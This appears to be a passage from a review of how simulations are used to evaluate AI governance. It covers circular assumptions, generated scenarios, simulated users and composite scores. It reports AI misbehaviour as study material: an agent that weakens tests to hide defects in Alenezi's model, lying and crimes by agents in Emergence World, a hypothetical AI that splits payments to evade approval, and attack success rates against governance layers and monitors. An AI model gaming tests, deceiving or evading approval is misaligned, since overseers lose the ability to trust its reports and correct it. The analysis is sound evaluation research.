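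The methods section gives little reason to think that any agent did this work. The models, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude 3, are represented by their "behavioral characteristics", a term Rath doesn't define. Whether an answer counts as correct depends on "simulation parameters". Some of Rath's measures, such as the similarity between an agent's earlier and later answers, would need real text, but Rath doesn't say where that text came from.

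Several numbers are inputs. Rath chose how many workflows of each type to simulate, how to combine twelve measures of consistency into one stability index (where 1 means perfectly stable), and what value of the index counts as drift. The 73 interactions and the fall in task success are outputs, in the sense that the program calculated them.

The onset of drift depends on the threshold and on how fast the simulated agents deteriorate. In the simulated control group, the index starts at 0.94 and at first falls by 0.08 every 50 interactions. At that rate, it reaches 0.85, the threshold behind the 73-interaction figure, after about 56 interactions. The methods section defines drift more strictly, requiring the index to stay below 0.75 for three measurements in a row. Merely reaching 0.75 at the same rate would take about 119 interactions. Rath does not state the rule that makes the agents deteriorate,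 and has promised but not released the code. Until it is available, nobody else can tell whether Rath entered the decline directly or derived it from a more basic assumption.

The comparison between drifting and stable workflows is also partly circular. Drifting workflows needed 0.98 human interventions per task, against 0.31 for stable ones, but the rate of human intervention is one of the twelve measures in the index that separates the two groups.

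Rath's abstract is suitably cautious and describes what drift "could" do. But the limitations section reads as if the study had taken place in the field. It refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and to observation windows of up to 18 months, though elsewhere the paper describes these windows as simulated time.

In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) argue that an agent without adaptive governance will break a safety limit within hundreds of operations. They support this with Rath's 73 interactions and 42% reduction, and with a two-week study by Shapira and colleagues in which real agents ran and failed in eleven documented cases. They write that Rath "simulates" the workflows, but under the heading "Anchoring to observed data". In their discussion they call the numbers "observed drift rates", and in their conclusion they cite "Agent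 Drift measurements" as helping to confirm that degradation is "an empirically observed phenomenon".

So Marín and Chaudhary express the caveat in only one verb and then drop it. They are more careful elsewhere, crediting Rath for the figures on reducing drift and saying plainly that they have not evaluated their own system empirically. But they also suggest using the 73-interaction onset, which came from a simulation, to calibrate a future mathematical model of drift.

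### Why more runs don't help

A small calculation shows the circularity in its simplest form. Suppose a company has 100 agents, each with a 2% chance of causing an incident in any month. The company assumes that its governance layer halves this risk. With *p* for the monthly risk and *e* for the assumed effect of the layer:

```
expected incidents without the layer = agents × months × p           = 24 a year
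expected incidents with the layer    = agents × months × p × (1 − e) = 12 a year
reduction = 1 − 12/24 = e = 50%
```

The number of agents, the number of months and the underlying risk all cancel out, and the assumed effect is left. A computer drawing random numbers will get slightly different totals each time, and more runs bring the average closer to 50%:

| Runs of each version | Typical 95% interval for the reduction |
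|---|---|
| 10 | 39% to 61% |
| 100 | 47% to 53% |
| 1,000 | 48.9% to 51.1% |
| 10,000 | 49.7% to 50.3% |

This table would be the same if the company's real governance layer prevented only 10% of incidents. When a real model acts in the simulation, extra runs add information about that model, but here they only measure the company's own assumption more precisely.

Significance tests mislead for the same reason. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no true difference. In a simulation of this kind the modeller built the difference in, so there is nothing to test. *Theoretical evidence that root penetration ability interacts with soil compaction regimes*, a simulation study of plant roots, gives this as a reason for reporting no significance tests at all. Another reason is that the modeller can add runs almost freely, and with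 enough of them even a minuscule effect becomes significant. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2018 Winter Simulation Conference* makes this argument and credits it partly to *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, by White, Rassweiler and colleagues. If the company assumed that its layer prevents 1% of incidents, or about one every four years, 10,000 runs of each version would usually give a significant result.

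Prakash and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for all 105 of their comparisons. They put more weight on effect sizes, as White and colleagues recommend, but these have a weakness here too, because they depend on how much random variation the modellers put in. Their measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of results. For the time taken to revoke credentials, it is 6.06, which is very large. The averages differ by 12.4 days, so the spread must be only about two days. Real hospitals would probably vary far more.

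Such statistics have a modest use. *Design and evaluation of an agent-based digital-twin-inspired simulation for metacognition research*, which simulates students, treats its p-values as a check on whether results hold up when the random starting conditions change, and warns that these values are not evidence about real learners.

### What these models are good for

The circularity is complete only when a model is as simple as the one above. In a more complex model, assumptions can combine in ways that their author didn't foresee. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends testing AI regulation in simulation to reveal unintended consequences, not to predict outcomes. Even the hospital simulation produced an unexpected result of this kind. In the two smaller organisations, a rise in the number of agents without an owner tended to precede a rise in incidents, as expected of a warning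 sign. In the largest, the correlation was negative, perhaps because incidents levelled off while the number of ownerless agents kept growing.

*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) simulates 52 weeks of work by a software team with eight developers, without running any AI. One assumption is that an AI agent repairing a failed test has a 15% chance of hiding each defect, for instance by weakening the test, instead of fixing it. In the simulation, agents made releases faster, but in a team with strong tests they also increased the number of failed releases from 0.31 to 0.41 a week. Strong tests detect more defects, so the agent has more opportunities to hide one. Alenezi had not predicted this increase. It follows from the assumptions, but few people would have seen it by reading them.

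The next step is to find out which assumption matters most, and this is the purpose of sensitivity analysis. None of the twelve numbers describing the AI's effects had a direct measurement behind it, so Alenezi gave each a wide range. The range for coding speed runs from 20% slower with AI to 60% faster, which covers two real experiments with opposite results. The program then drew 600 combinations from these ranges and simulated each one. For the team with strong tests, the probability of hiding a defect almost entirely determined whether agents lowered the share of releases that failed:

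| Probability of hiding a defect | Combinations in which agents lowered the failure share |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 100% |
| 10% to 15% | 72% |
| 20% or more | 2.5% |

A company now knows what to measure before letting agents repair their own tests. Alenezi points out that the 72% depends on the ranges chosen for the other numbers, so it is not the probability that agents help. A similar analysis of the hospital scheme would vary its detection rates and probably show that they determine nearly all of the results. If the full scheme detected no more than the generic framework, most of its advantage would disappear.

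Sensitivity analysis cannot test an assumption that every run shares. Alenezi at first assumed that developers who write code faster will also produce more changes. Under that assumption, AI-generated code added 10% to the time between writing a change and releasing it in a team with few reviewers. When Alenezi held the amount of work constant instead, this time fell by 2.5%. None of the 600 combinations could have revealed this, because they all contained the original assumption. The simulated teams' failure rates did not recover within 28 weeks of adopting AI, but Alenezi attributes this largely to the learning speed assumed in the model.

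The objection is also weaker when part of the simulation is real. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests a policy that decides how much authority to give an AI. The paper sets the AI's behaviour to be reliable, noisy, improving or degraded, but the policy makes real decisions, which can be checked because the AI's true condition is known. The policy did give the AI less authority when the AI's behaviour deteriorated. A company could test its own monitoring software similarly by feeding it scripted misconduct. It would learn whether the monitor catches that misconduct, but not how often a real AI would attempt it.

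Such a model becomes evidence about the world once its inputs are measured. A hospital could use its personnel records to measure how often agents lose their owners, and estimate the detection rate by planting known faults and counting how many the scheme catches. The result then has to reflect the uncertainty in those measurements. Suppose the company with 100 agents ran two equal pilots, and had 20 incidents without the governance layer and 10 with it. The best estimate is again a 50% reduction, but pilots this small are compatible with anything from a 77% reduction to a 7% increase. Ten thousand simulated runs at exactly 50% would hide that range. A better simulation would draw a different value from that range for each run, and its interval would stay wide however many runs the company did.

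When the inputs are measured, a team can also compare the simulation's output with a real year. *Quantifying the effect of complications on patient flow, costs and surgical throughputs* did this for a surgical department. The real department had an average wait of 11 days and completed 164 operations, while the simulated one had an average wait of 9 days and completed 193. The paper accepts the model because neither difference was statistically significant over 30 runs. But the number of runs was chosen by the modellers, and with a few hundred runs the same gap of 29 operations would have been significant, so the model would have been rejected. It would have been better to decide beforehand whether an error of 18% was small enough for the decision at hand.

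## Generated scenarios and simulated people

When a real AI model acts in a simulation, researchers can use the log to count how often it breaks a rule, instead of assuming a rate. But the designers still choose which situations the AI meets and who plays the people it deals with, and either choice can change the violation rate several-fold.

### Five ways to make a scenario

The simplest method is a template. The insurer from the earlier example could write "a claim for [type of damage], worth £[amount], reported [number] days late" and have a program fill in the blanks. Since the program sets every fact, each case comes with a known right answer, and the program can generate every combination. However, it can't produce anything the designers didn't think of. GovernBench, the benchmark in *VeriWeave Govern*, builds its 60,000 cases from a fixed grammar of this kind. They span five areas,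 including healthcare and finance, and feature forged signatures, outdated documents and actions that no policy mentions. *VeriWeave Govern* notes that the generator can't reproduce the ambiguity, office politics and undocumented habits of a real workplace.

Designers can also turn a rule book into test cases. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* does this with an ontology, a machine-readable description of an industry's concepts, roles and regulations. For each regulation, the procedure requires at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should spot a breach. If the rule has a threshold, such as the US duty to report transactions above $10,000, the procedure adds cases just above and just below it. It also adds attacks on every action the agent is allowed to take.

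The results were modest. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write 60 sets of 30 scenarios, 15 sets for each of four methods. They then counted how many of 125 regulatory requirements the scenarios tested and how many of 25 planted faults they exposed.

| What the model received | Requirements covered | Planted faults exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
| Invented personas combined with types of situation | 33% | 53% |
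| Passages of text from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The full ontology | 48% | 40% |

The ontology's lead over personas was the only statistically clear difference in coverage. It held when two other models wrote scenarios, bringing the total to 5,400 scenarios. The differences in exposed faults could easily be due to chance. Even the best method missed half of the requirements, while the researchers' proposed standard for certifying an agent is 95% coverage. The shortfall is partly because they withheld 30% of the ontology's rules as a check against circularity.

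A rule book is also little help in finding failures that don't originate in a rule. At a Vietnamese bank, an agent the researchers were testing missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a setting stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. A tester working from the rule "check every customer against the list" would see nothing in it to suggest testing names with accents.

A language model can write scenarios without a rule book. This takes little work, since a job title and an industry were enough to produce the 41% in the table. It also produces situations that no template contains, but nobody can list what the model left out. Explicitly asking for something helps. All four methods covered about 90% of a list of six attack types, which the researchers attribute to prompts that asked for attacks.

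Sampling from real records preserves real frequencies and odd combinations of facts. *LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) partly follows this approach to test personal assistants. It starts from 3,374 records of people's movements and a pool of a million user profiles, but a language model invents the events and requests, and a formula sets when the user next needs help. The 1,200 scenarios cover eight areas of life equally, regardless of how often real people ask about each. Duan and colleagues note that privacy and ethics restrict real user data, and that public logs covering several years are extremely scarce.

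An insurer is better placed because it has an archive of claims. But the archive contains only events that happened and that somebody noticed. Undiscovered fraud appears in it as honest claims, and customers who wrote to human claims handlers had no reason to hide instructions to an AI in their letters.

Finally, a team can plant faults and measure the detection rate. The ontology study planted false statements in the agent's instructions, for instance that a loan counts as healthy until it is 30 days overdue, when the correct limit is 10. The resulting rate doesn't cover faults that nobody thought to plant. Even a relevant scenario may not expose a fault. The ontology-based sets written by Claude contained a suitable scenario for 55% of the faults but exposed only 40% when a faulty agent ran through them. This gap nearly vanished or reversed with the other two models, so it may depend more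 on the model than on the method.

### From simulated cases to a real violation rate

None of these methods produces hard and easy cases in the proportions of real use, except sampling from records. To get from a simulation to a prediction, the insurer needs this formula:

```
deployed violation rate =
    sum over all case types of
        share of that type in real use × violation rate on that type
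```

Suppose the AI commits a violation in 2% of hard claims and 0.01% of routine ones. The designers make 10% of the simulated claims hard because hard claims are more interesting, but only 1% of real claims are hard. The violation rate in the simulation is then 10% × 2% + 90% × 0.01%, or about 0.21%, while the real rate is 1% × 2% + 99% × 0.01%, or about 0.03%. If 0.5% of real claims, which the insurer had counted as routine, belong to a type that nobody generated, and the AI commits a violation in 5% of those, the real rate rises to about 0.055%.

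| | Hard | Routine | Never generated | Violation rate | Violations in 73,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated year | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.209% | 153 |
| Real year | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0.030% | 22 |
| Real year with the missing type | 1% | 98.5% | 0.5% | 0.055% | 40 |

In the second row, the simulated rate is seven times the real one, even though the simulation correctly measured the AI's behaviour on both types.

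The mix of hard and routine claims can also change which of two governance layers looks better. A rival layer might halve the violation rate on hard claims to 1% but allow violations in 0.05% of routine claims. Its overall violation rate would be lower than the original layer's in the simulation (0.145% against 0.209%) but higher in real use (0.060% against 0.030%).

GovernBench appears to show how directly the mix of attacks can determine a result. It contains seven kinds of attack. *VeriWeave Govern* reports that attacks succeeded 71.4% of the time against a system that grants permissions by job role, and 85.7% of the time against one that grants them by attributes of the user and the situation. Against VeriWeave itself, attacks succeeded 57.2% of the time without the check on supporting evidence, and 14.3% of the time without the rule that sends unknown actions to a human. These rates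 are almost exactly 5/7, 6/7, 4/7 and 1/7. The most likely explanation is that each kind made up a seventh of the attacks, and that each system stopped a given kind either nearly always or almost never. If half of the attacks had been forged signatures, the same systems would have received quite different scores.

The usual correction is *reweighting*. The insurer keeps the violation rates from the simulation but replaces the simulated shares of hard and routine claims with real ones, such as those from last year's claims. Each hard claim then counts as 1% ÷ 10% = 0.1 of a claim, and each routine claim as 99% ÷ 90% = 1.1. The simulated year's 146 violations on hard claims become 14.6 and its 6.6 on routine claims become 7.2, which gives the correct total of 22.

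Reweighting makes it sensible to generate hard claims more often than they occur in reality. A simulated year with the real mix would contain only about 15 violations on hard claims, too few for a precise rate, whereas this one contains 146. But reweighting works only if the simulated hard claims are as hard as the real ones. If the AI fails on 4% of real hard claims instead of 2%, the true figure is 0.05%, and reweighting cannot reveal it. The weights also go out of date when the mix changes during the year.

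Reweighting can't repair a missing type either. The weight would be 0.5% ÷ 0%, which is undefined, and there are no simulated cases to apply it to. The insurer would still predict 22 violations and get 40, because the unseen type accounts for nearly half of the violations despite being only one claim in 200.

The insurer can measure how large the gap might be by taking a random sample of real claims and counting those that fit none of the generated types. If 0.5% don't fit, at worst the AI commits a violation in every such claim, which adds 365 violations a year. The prediction is then between 22 and 387 violations a year, a range too wide to be much use. The insurer could narrow it by reading the claims that didn't fit and generating more like them, but not by generating another 73,000 claims with the old generator.

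### When one source writes the questions and the answers

The formula assumes that the grader recognises a violation. This assumption is doubtful when the same source supplies the scenarios, the governance rules and the correct answers.

Suppose the law keeps a home insured for 30 days after a missed payment, and the insurer's rule book omits this. A generator working from the rule book produces no claims that depend on the grace period. If one arises by accident, the governance layer blocks the payment, and the grader, using the same rule book, marks the block as correct. The results then show perfect agreement between the governance layer and the grader, even though the insurer is refusing valid claims.

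*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* uses the same ontology to inform the agent, generate the tests and judge the answers. The researchers present this as an advantage because a better ontology improves all three. An omission also damages all three, and they accept that a regulation missing from the ontology creates a "systematic blind spot".

As precautions, the researchers withheld rules and drew the checklist of 125 requirements from primary legal sources instead of the ontology. But they concede that the same person designed the ontology and the checklist, which makes this a "pseudo-control". Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the scenarios it had written, and it remained the judge when other models wrote them. An agent must pass 95% of its tests to be approved, but the researchers call this threshold illustrative because they have not calibrated it against real incidents.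 The paper discloses that one of the two researchers founded the company that develops the platform.

GovernBench provides a rare measurement of how much a shared source can matter. Its answer key encodes the same rules about evidence and review that VeriWeave enforces, which the researchers list as a limitation and call "synthetic oracle alignment". VeriWeave made the right decision in 98.9% of the 60,000 cases and never allowed an action it should have stopped.

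They also wrote 150 cases based on EU and Austrian law and gave them to two people, who judged them separately without seeing the system's decisions. The two agreed on every case. VeriWeave matched their answers in 80% of cases. In all 30 errors, it asked for human approval of an action that both people would have allowed. These were 30 of the 80 actions that should have gone through without review.

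The researchers' draft answers had marked the same 30 cases for review, so VeriWeave would have scored 100% against those drafts. Two general-purpose policy engines, OPA and Cedar, ran a translation of the same policy and also scored 80%. Gemma 4 31B, a language model that received only the facts of each case and summaries of the law, agreed with the two people 97.3% of the time. It allowed nothing forbidden either, though it sent three cases for review that it should have refused.

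Here the shared assumption was too cautious, so it wasted staff time but let nothing dangerous through. An assumption that was too lax would have been just as hard to detect. The check needed only two people and 150 cases to reveal what 60,000 generated cases could not. It is still limited, because the researchers wrote the cases and two people's agreement doesn't settle what the law requires.

*MI9* has the same difficulty, except that its tests depend on a single model family rather than a rule book. Gemini models wrote its 1,033 scenarios, produced the activity logs and scored the results, and MI9 detected 99.81% of the violations. The researchers used separate prompts for writing and judging and hid the intended answers from the judge. But the logs use MI9's own event types, which include internal steps such as a change of goal, while the two rival monitoring tools covered mainly tool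 calls and technical events. The researchers acknowledge that real agents may not expose their internal steps and that MI9 still needs validation in live use.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Violation rates also depend on how people treat the AI. A customer who explains everything clearly and accepts the first answer gives it few chances to go wrong.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves airline and shop customers under company rules. A language model normally plays the customer. In this study, the people between them played the customer in the same 165 tasks as the simulators, with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, and the highest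 was 77.8%. With that simulator, the agent failed about two-fifths less often than it did with people.

The simulators were too cooperative. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and simulators used less accusatory language than people. Just 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators tended to supply a full name, email address and order number at once, where a person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah".

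Telling the simulator to behave more like a person does not reliably make it more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's prompt based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall human-likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Groups of real participants score 92.7 when compared with one another. The human data are imperfect too, because the participants were paid to act out a written task and had no flight or refund of their own at stake.

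Similar averages can hide large errors in both directions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shop tasks from τ-bench so that the agent's success rate with simulated customers ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

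Luck probably explains part of the first gap, since the researchers ran each task only five times to measure its difficulty, and a task can fail all five by chance. Luck is a poor explanation for the second gap, because it would tend to move a 60% rate towards the average for all tasks, about 68%, not down to 39%. Still, each difficulty level had only three tasks.

Seshadri and colleagues also kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A company that updates its simulated customers between two simulated years could easily mistake such a jump for an improvement in its AI.

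Both studies used models that are now old, but Huang (2026) reports in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* that newer ones still differ from people. Huang took about 1,800 real conversations in which the AI had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. A simulator wrote the user's next message, and a grader compared it with what the user really wrote. The table shows how often simulated and real users disputed the AI's reply or insisted on their own view.

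| Who wrote the next message | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real users were more than twice as likely to object when the AI disagreed with them, but disagreement made no difference to how often GPT-6 Luna objected when simulating users. The two larger Claude models responded to disagreement about as strongly as people did but objected far more often overall. Haiku came closest to the real figures, although Huang tested the Claude models on only 200 conversations. The graders were language models, and one alternative grader found almost no gap between Luna and real users, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

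Luna's behaviour did depend on whether the AI was right. When the AI endorsed a mistaken belief, Luna objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. Huang had another language model examine 20 of these conversations. In ten of them, Luna had corrected the belief it was supposed to hold, which no real user had done.

If a simulated customer is meant to believe, wrongly, that a policy covers flooding, and the AI agrees, the customer may well point out the mistake. A real customer would probably take the money. The simulation would therefore show fewer wrongful payments than the insurer should expect. Reweighting would not correct this, because the error is in the violation rate, not the share of flood claims.

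Examples of real messages brought Luna's overall rate of objections closer to the human rate, but Luna still objected equally often whether the AI agreed or disagreed. Luna did better when instructed to use only what the user had shown they knew. It mostly stopped correcting its own side, but it still disputed challenges it considered wrong.

### Simulated populations

A simulated year needs thousands of customers, and they should differ as much as real customers do. Designers usually try to create this variety by giving the model a description of each one. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* cautions that varied descriptions do not ensure varied behaviour, because a model's training may pull all of its characters towards the same socially acceptable answers.

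In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tested whether simulated people keep to their descriptions. They built about 1,200 characters from real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Each character had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Three models played the characters in 3,895 conversations about topics such as retirement age and automation.

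By a strict standard, only 32% to 45% of the characters expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations, and only 2% to 6% changed over the rest of the experiment. Checking a simulated population only for gradual change would therefore miss most of the mismatches between assigned and expressed values, because they are present from the start.

The errors skewed the population's overall mix of values. Characters with moderate positions on both scales made up 19.8% of the population at the start, but only 7% to 13% came across that way by the end. The group that emphasised both tradition and survival grew from 10.3% to between 18% and 39%, depending on the model. These figures rely on a language model to identify values in conversation, and Atif and colleagues treat them as approximate.

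GPT-4o played characters less faithfully when their descriptions included more detail. Removing age, occupation, religion and other personal facts from a small set of characters, leaving only their values, raised the share it played faithfully from 44% to 71%. An insurer that writes detailed biographies for its simulated customers might get a less accurate population than one that specifies only what matters for a claim.

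How much simulated characters resemble one another depends on the model. Characters played by GPT-4o were more alike in conversational style than the participants in a collection of human discussions. Those played by Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, varied more than the humans did.

Simulated customers also represent some groups better than others. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white American speakers of standard English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The typical gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the two groups' success rates were further apart, at 52.1% and 33.4%, though the researchers could recruit only 22 older speakers of the vernacular. Differences between young participants in the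 United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not statistically significant. A simulated year with only one type of customer would not show the insurer that its AI serves some customers worse than others.

### Why use simulated people at all

Despite these faults, simulated people allow some tests that can't be run with real people. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, emphasise repeatability. Designers can give two versions of a governance layer the same customers, or change one trait of a customer, such as patience, and keep the rest identical. Real customers can't repeat a conversation under the same conditions, because they remember the previous one. Exact repetition is easiest with scripted customers, because a language model may answer differently each time and its provider may update or withdraw it.

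Another reason to invent customers is privacy, since a real claims file can contain medical details, bank accounts and photographs of someone's home that could leak. Balog and Zhai also mention that simulation costs little and saves real users time.

Generated scenarios are probably most useful for rare or dangerous events. If one claim in 10,000 comes from an organised fraudster, a real year of 73,000 claims contains about seven such claims. A simulation can generate a thousand without paying out any money, and the insurer can study where its checks fail. The insurer can also use simulated customers in distress to test whether an AI escalates their messages to a human, which would be unethical to test on real customers.

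Tests like these are meant to find weaknesses, so the simulated fraudster doesn't have to be typical. One successful trick reveals a gap in the governance layer, even if no real fraudster has tried it. Estimating how often customers will be defrauded or wrongly refused is much harder, because it requires realistic simulated people and a realistic mix of cases.

The choice of simulator depends on which of these the team wants. As in the rest of the simulated world, scripts give more control and language models give more flexibility. Balog and Zhai add that language models are hard to limit to the knowledge and attention of an ordinary person. A third option, a model trained on records of real behaviour, can predict that behaviour well but needs a lot of data and is hard to interpret.

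*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* similarly ranks the uses of people simulated by models. Role-playing and training games come first. Exploration comes second, provided that the patterns persist with a different seed, a reworded prompt and a different model. Precise numerical prediction comes last and, according to the review, is not supported by current methods.

Passing those checks doesn't show that people would behave the same way. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a team compare its systems broadly with simulated users, then have real people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each area and includes both easy and hard ones. The team should report whether the ranking of the systems and its main conclusions stayed the same.

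## What the scores measure

At the end of a run, the team reduces its log of everything the AI did to a few scores. Four are common. A *compliance rate* is the share of actions or cases without a violation, and a *violation count* is the number of violations in the year. A *drift index* measures how far the AI's behaviour has moved from an earlier baseline. A *composite governance score* averages several measures into one number. A useful score would differ between good governance, bad governance and an AI that had simply stopped working, as some agents in MerchantBench largely did, but none of these four does so reliably.

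| Score | Good governance | Bad governance | AI has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | High | Low, unless harmless actions swamp the violations | 100%, or undefined |
| Violation count | Low | High, unless the grader misses them | Zero |
| Drift index | Stable, but moves if the AI improves | Stable if the AI was bad from the start | Moves once, then stable |
| Composite score | High | Depends on the weights | High on any part that only counts bad events |

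A compliance rate depends on its denominator. If an insurer's AI makes five model calls per claim and 73 wrongful payments in 73,000 claims, its violation rate is 0.1% per claim but 0.02% per call. If the AI began reading every file twice, the extra calls would lower its per-call rate further, even if it wrongly paid out just as much money.

Rates that describe the governance layer have a similar weakness. In simulation, the layer in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* intercepted 96.2% of a robot's unauthorised actions. At that rate, about 38 of every 1,000 attempts would get through, but a robot that made only ten attempts would usually have all of them blocked. The layer also reduced how often the robot carried on unsafely after conditions had deteriorated, from 100% of cases to 22.2%, though a robot that simply stopped at the first sign of trouble would have scored 0%.

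A drift index detects change, whether good or bad. The insurer's AI is drifting if it learns from a plumber's report to look for old leaks, but not if it has split large payments to avoid approval since day one. "Drift" also has other meanings. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, use "runtime drift" for failing sensors and slow connections, so their drift scores don't measure whether an AI's habits change over a year.

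### A composite score for robots

EmbodiedGovBench is a benchmark for the governance of household robots. Its composite score, GovScore, is the plain average of four parts: whether the robot uses only permitted abilities, how it recovers from faults, whether it stays within the rules after a software upgrade, and whether people can override it and trace what it did. Qin and colleagues tested four systems in 125 simulated scenarios.

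| System | Permissions | Recovery | Upgrades | Accountability | GovScore | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a governance layer | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 69.6% |
| Planner that favours feasible actions | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 89.6% |
| Planner that writes its own code | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 88.0% |
| Planner that pursues only the task | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 89.6% |

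Three systems with nearly equal success rates have quite different benchmark scores, so the benchmark captures something that task success misses. But all four systems score about 1.00 on recovery, including the three without a governance layer. Qin and colleagues attribute this to scenarios that did not stress recovery enough. A quarter of the composite score is therefore nearly constant, and without it the lowest score would drop from 0.58 to 0.44.

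Some of the underlying measures give good scores to systems that do nothing. In one set of scenarios, a person ordered the robot to stop or change course. Two of the systems never detected these orders, yet both got full marks for "override integrity" and the best possible response delay, zero, presumably because there was no response to measure. The governed planner detected every order and recorded a delay of 0.5.

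Qin and colleagues' principles include "Absence of governance failure is not governance success" and that a system should not earn a high score by refusing everything. But their formula for the permissions part starts from 1 and subtracts three measures of bad events, so a robot that did nothing all day would get a perfect score on it, if zero unauthorised actions out of zero counts as a rate of zero.

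GovScore and its parts contain 22 weights, none of them calibrated against evidence. The four systems kept the same order under three sets of weights, which gives the ranking some support. But someone deciding whether to let the robot into a house still can't tell from this what a score of 0.94 means. Qin and colleagues say that the score's ability to predict governance in deployment "remains undemonstrated". To demonstrate it, researchers would have to follow deployed systems and compare their GovScores with later incidents, audit findings and regulatory compliance.

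### Emergence World

Emergence World has the richest set of scores. Akkil and colleagues built five copies of a simulated town and put ten agents in each for 15 days. Four of the towns each ran on a different model. The fifth mixed all four, with three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini.

The towns had the same ten roles, more than 40 locations and more than 120 tools, and the same rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. An agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by presenting their achievements for the others to vote on. A 70% vote can change the town's rules, create a new agent or delete an existing one.

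Eleven indicators describe each town: survival, crimes, voting, buildings visited, tools used, public writing, relationships, the economy, additions to the constitution, "soft" violations such as lying, and new tools that agents built. The main results below come from the paper and from Akkil and colleagues' earlier blog post, which gives the crime totals.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes in favour | New articles in the constitution | Tools in common use | Confirmed lies |
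|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 98% | 32 | 72.6% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 55–85% | 12 | 76.9% | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | About 55% | 15 | 82.1% | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | Few votes | 0 | 56.4% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | No votes | 0 | 21.4% | 0 |

The GPT-5-mini town ranks second best on crime alone, but its agents did little, failed to keep up their energy, and were all dead within seven days. The Gemini and Grok towns both had about 46 crimes a day, but Gemini's total is almost four times as high because the Grok town lasted only about four days.

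Even the labels for whole towns are inconsistent. Akkil and colleagues define "collapse" as fewer than half of the original agents still operating. The GPT-5-mini and mixed towns both meet that definition, but they label the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction" and the mixed town "complexity". Their definition of dysfunction requires an intact population, but the GPT-5-mini town had no survivors.

In the Claude town, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. Akkil and colleagues consider 55–85% healthy and anything higher a sign of rubber-stamping. The agents' instructions told them not to vote for everything, which supports that reading. However, the voting rule would raise the figure anyway, because the proposer counts as a yes and a proposal passes automatically once six others agree. Proposals averaged 5.7 votes, so voting probably often closed before the last three agents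 had voted. Those agents may have agreed, objected or not been paying attention.

The insurer would have the same problem if its claims handler approved 98% of the AI's requests. The AI might be asking only for sensible things, or the handler might be approving requests without reading them. The insurer couldn't tell which from the approval rate, but it could find out by planting 20 requests that the handler should refuse.

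**Crimes.** When the blog post appeared in May 2026, Gizmodo pointed out that the experiment didn't seem to define a crime. The later paper defines it as a completed punch, theft or arson. But the agents' instructions list punching and intimidation among the ways to restore "influence", one of an agent's basic needs, and then add that violence is criminal. The agent in the role of conflict mediator is instructed to use "physical confrontations". An agent may therefore throw a punch because it disregards the rules or because it is trying to play its assigned part, and the crime count doesn't distinguish between the two.

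The totals depend heavily on what is counted. For the mixed town, the blog post reports 352 crimes, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and a language model that checked every action flagged 600 violations. The 600 also include lies, failed attempts and agents' mentions of earlier crimes. The paper doesn't explain the gap between 352 and 237.

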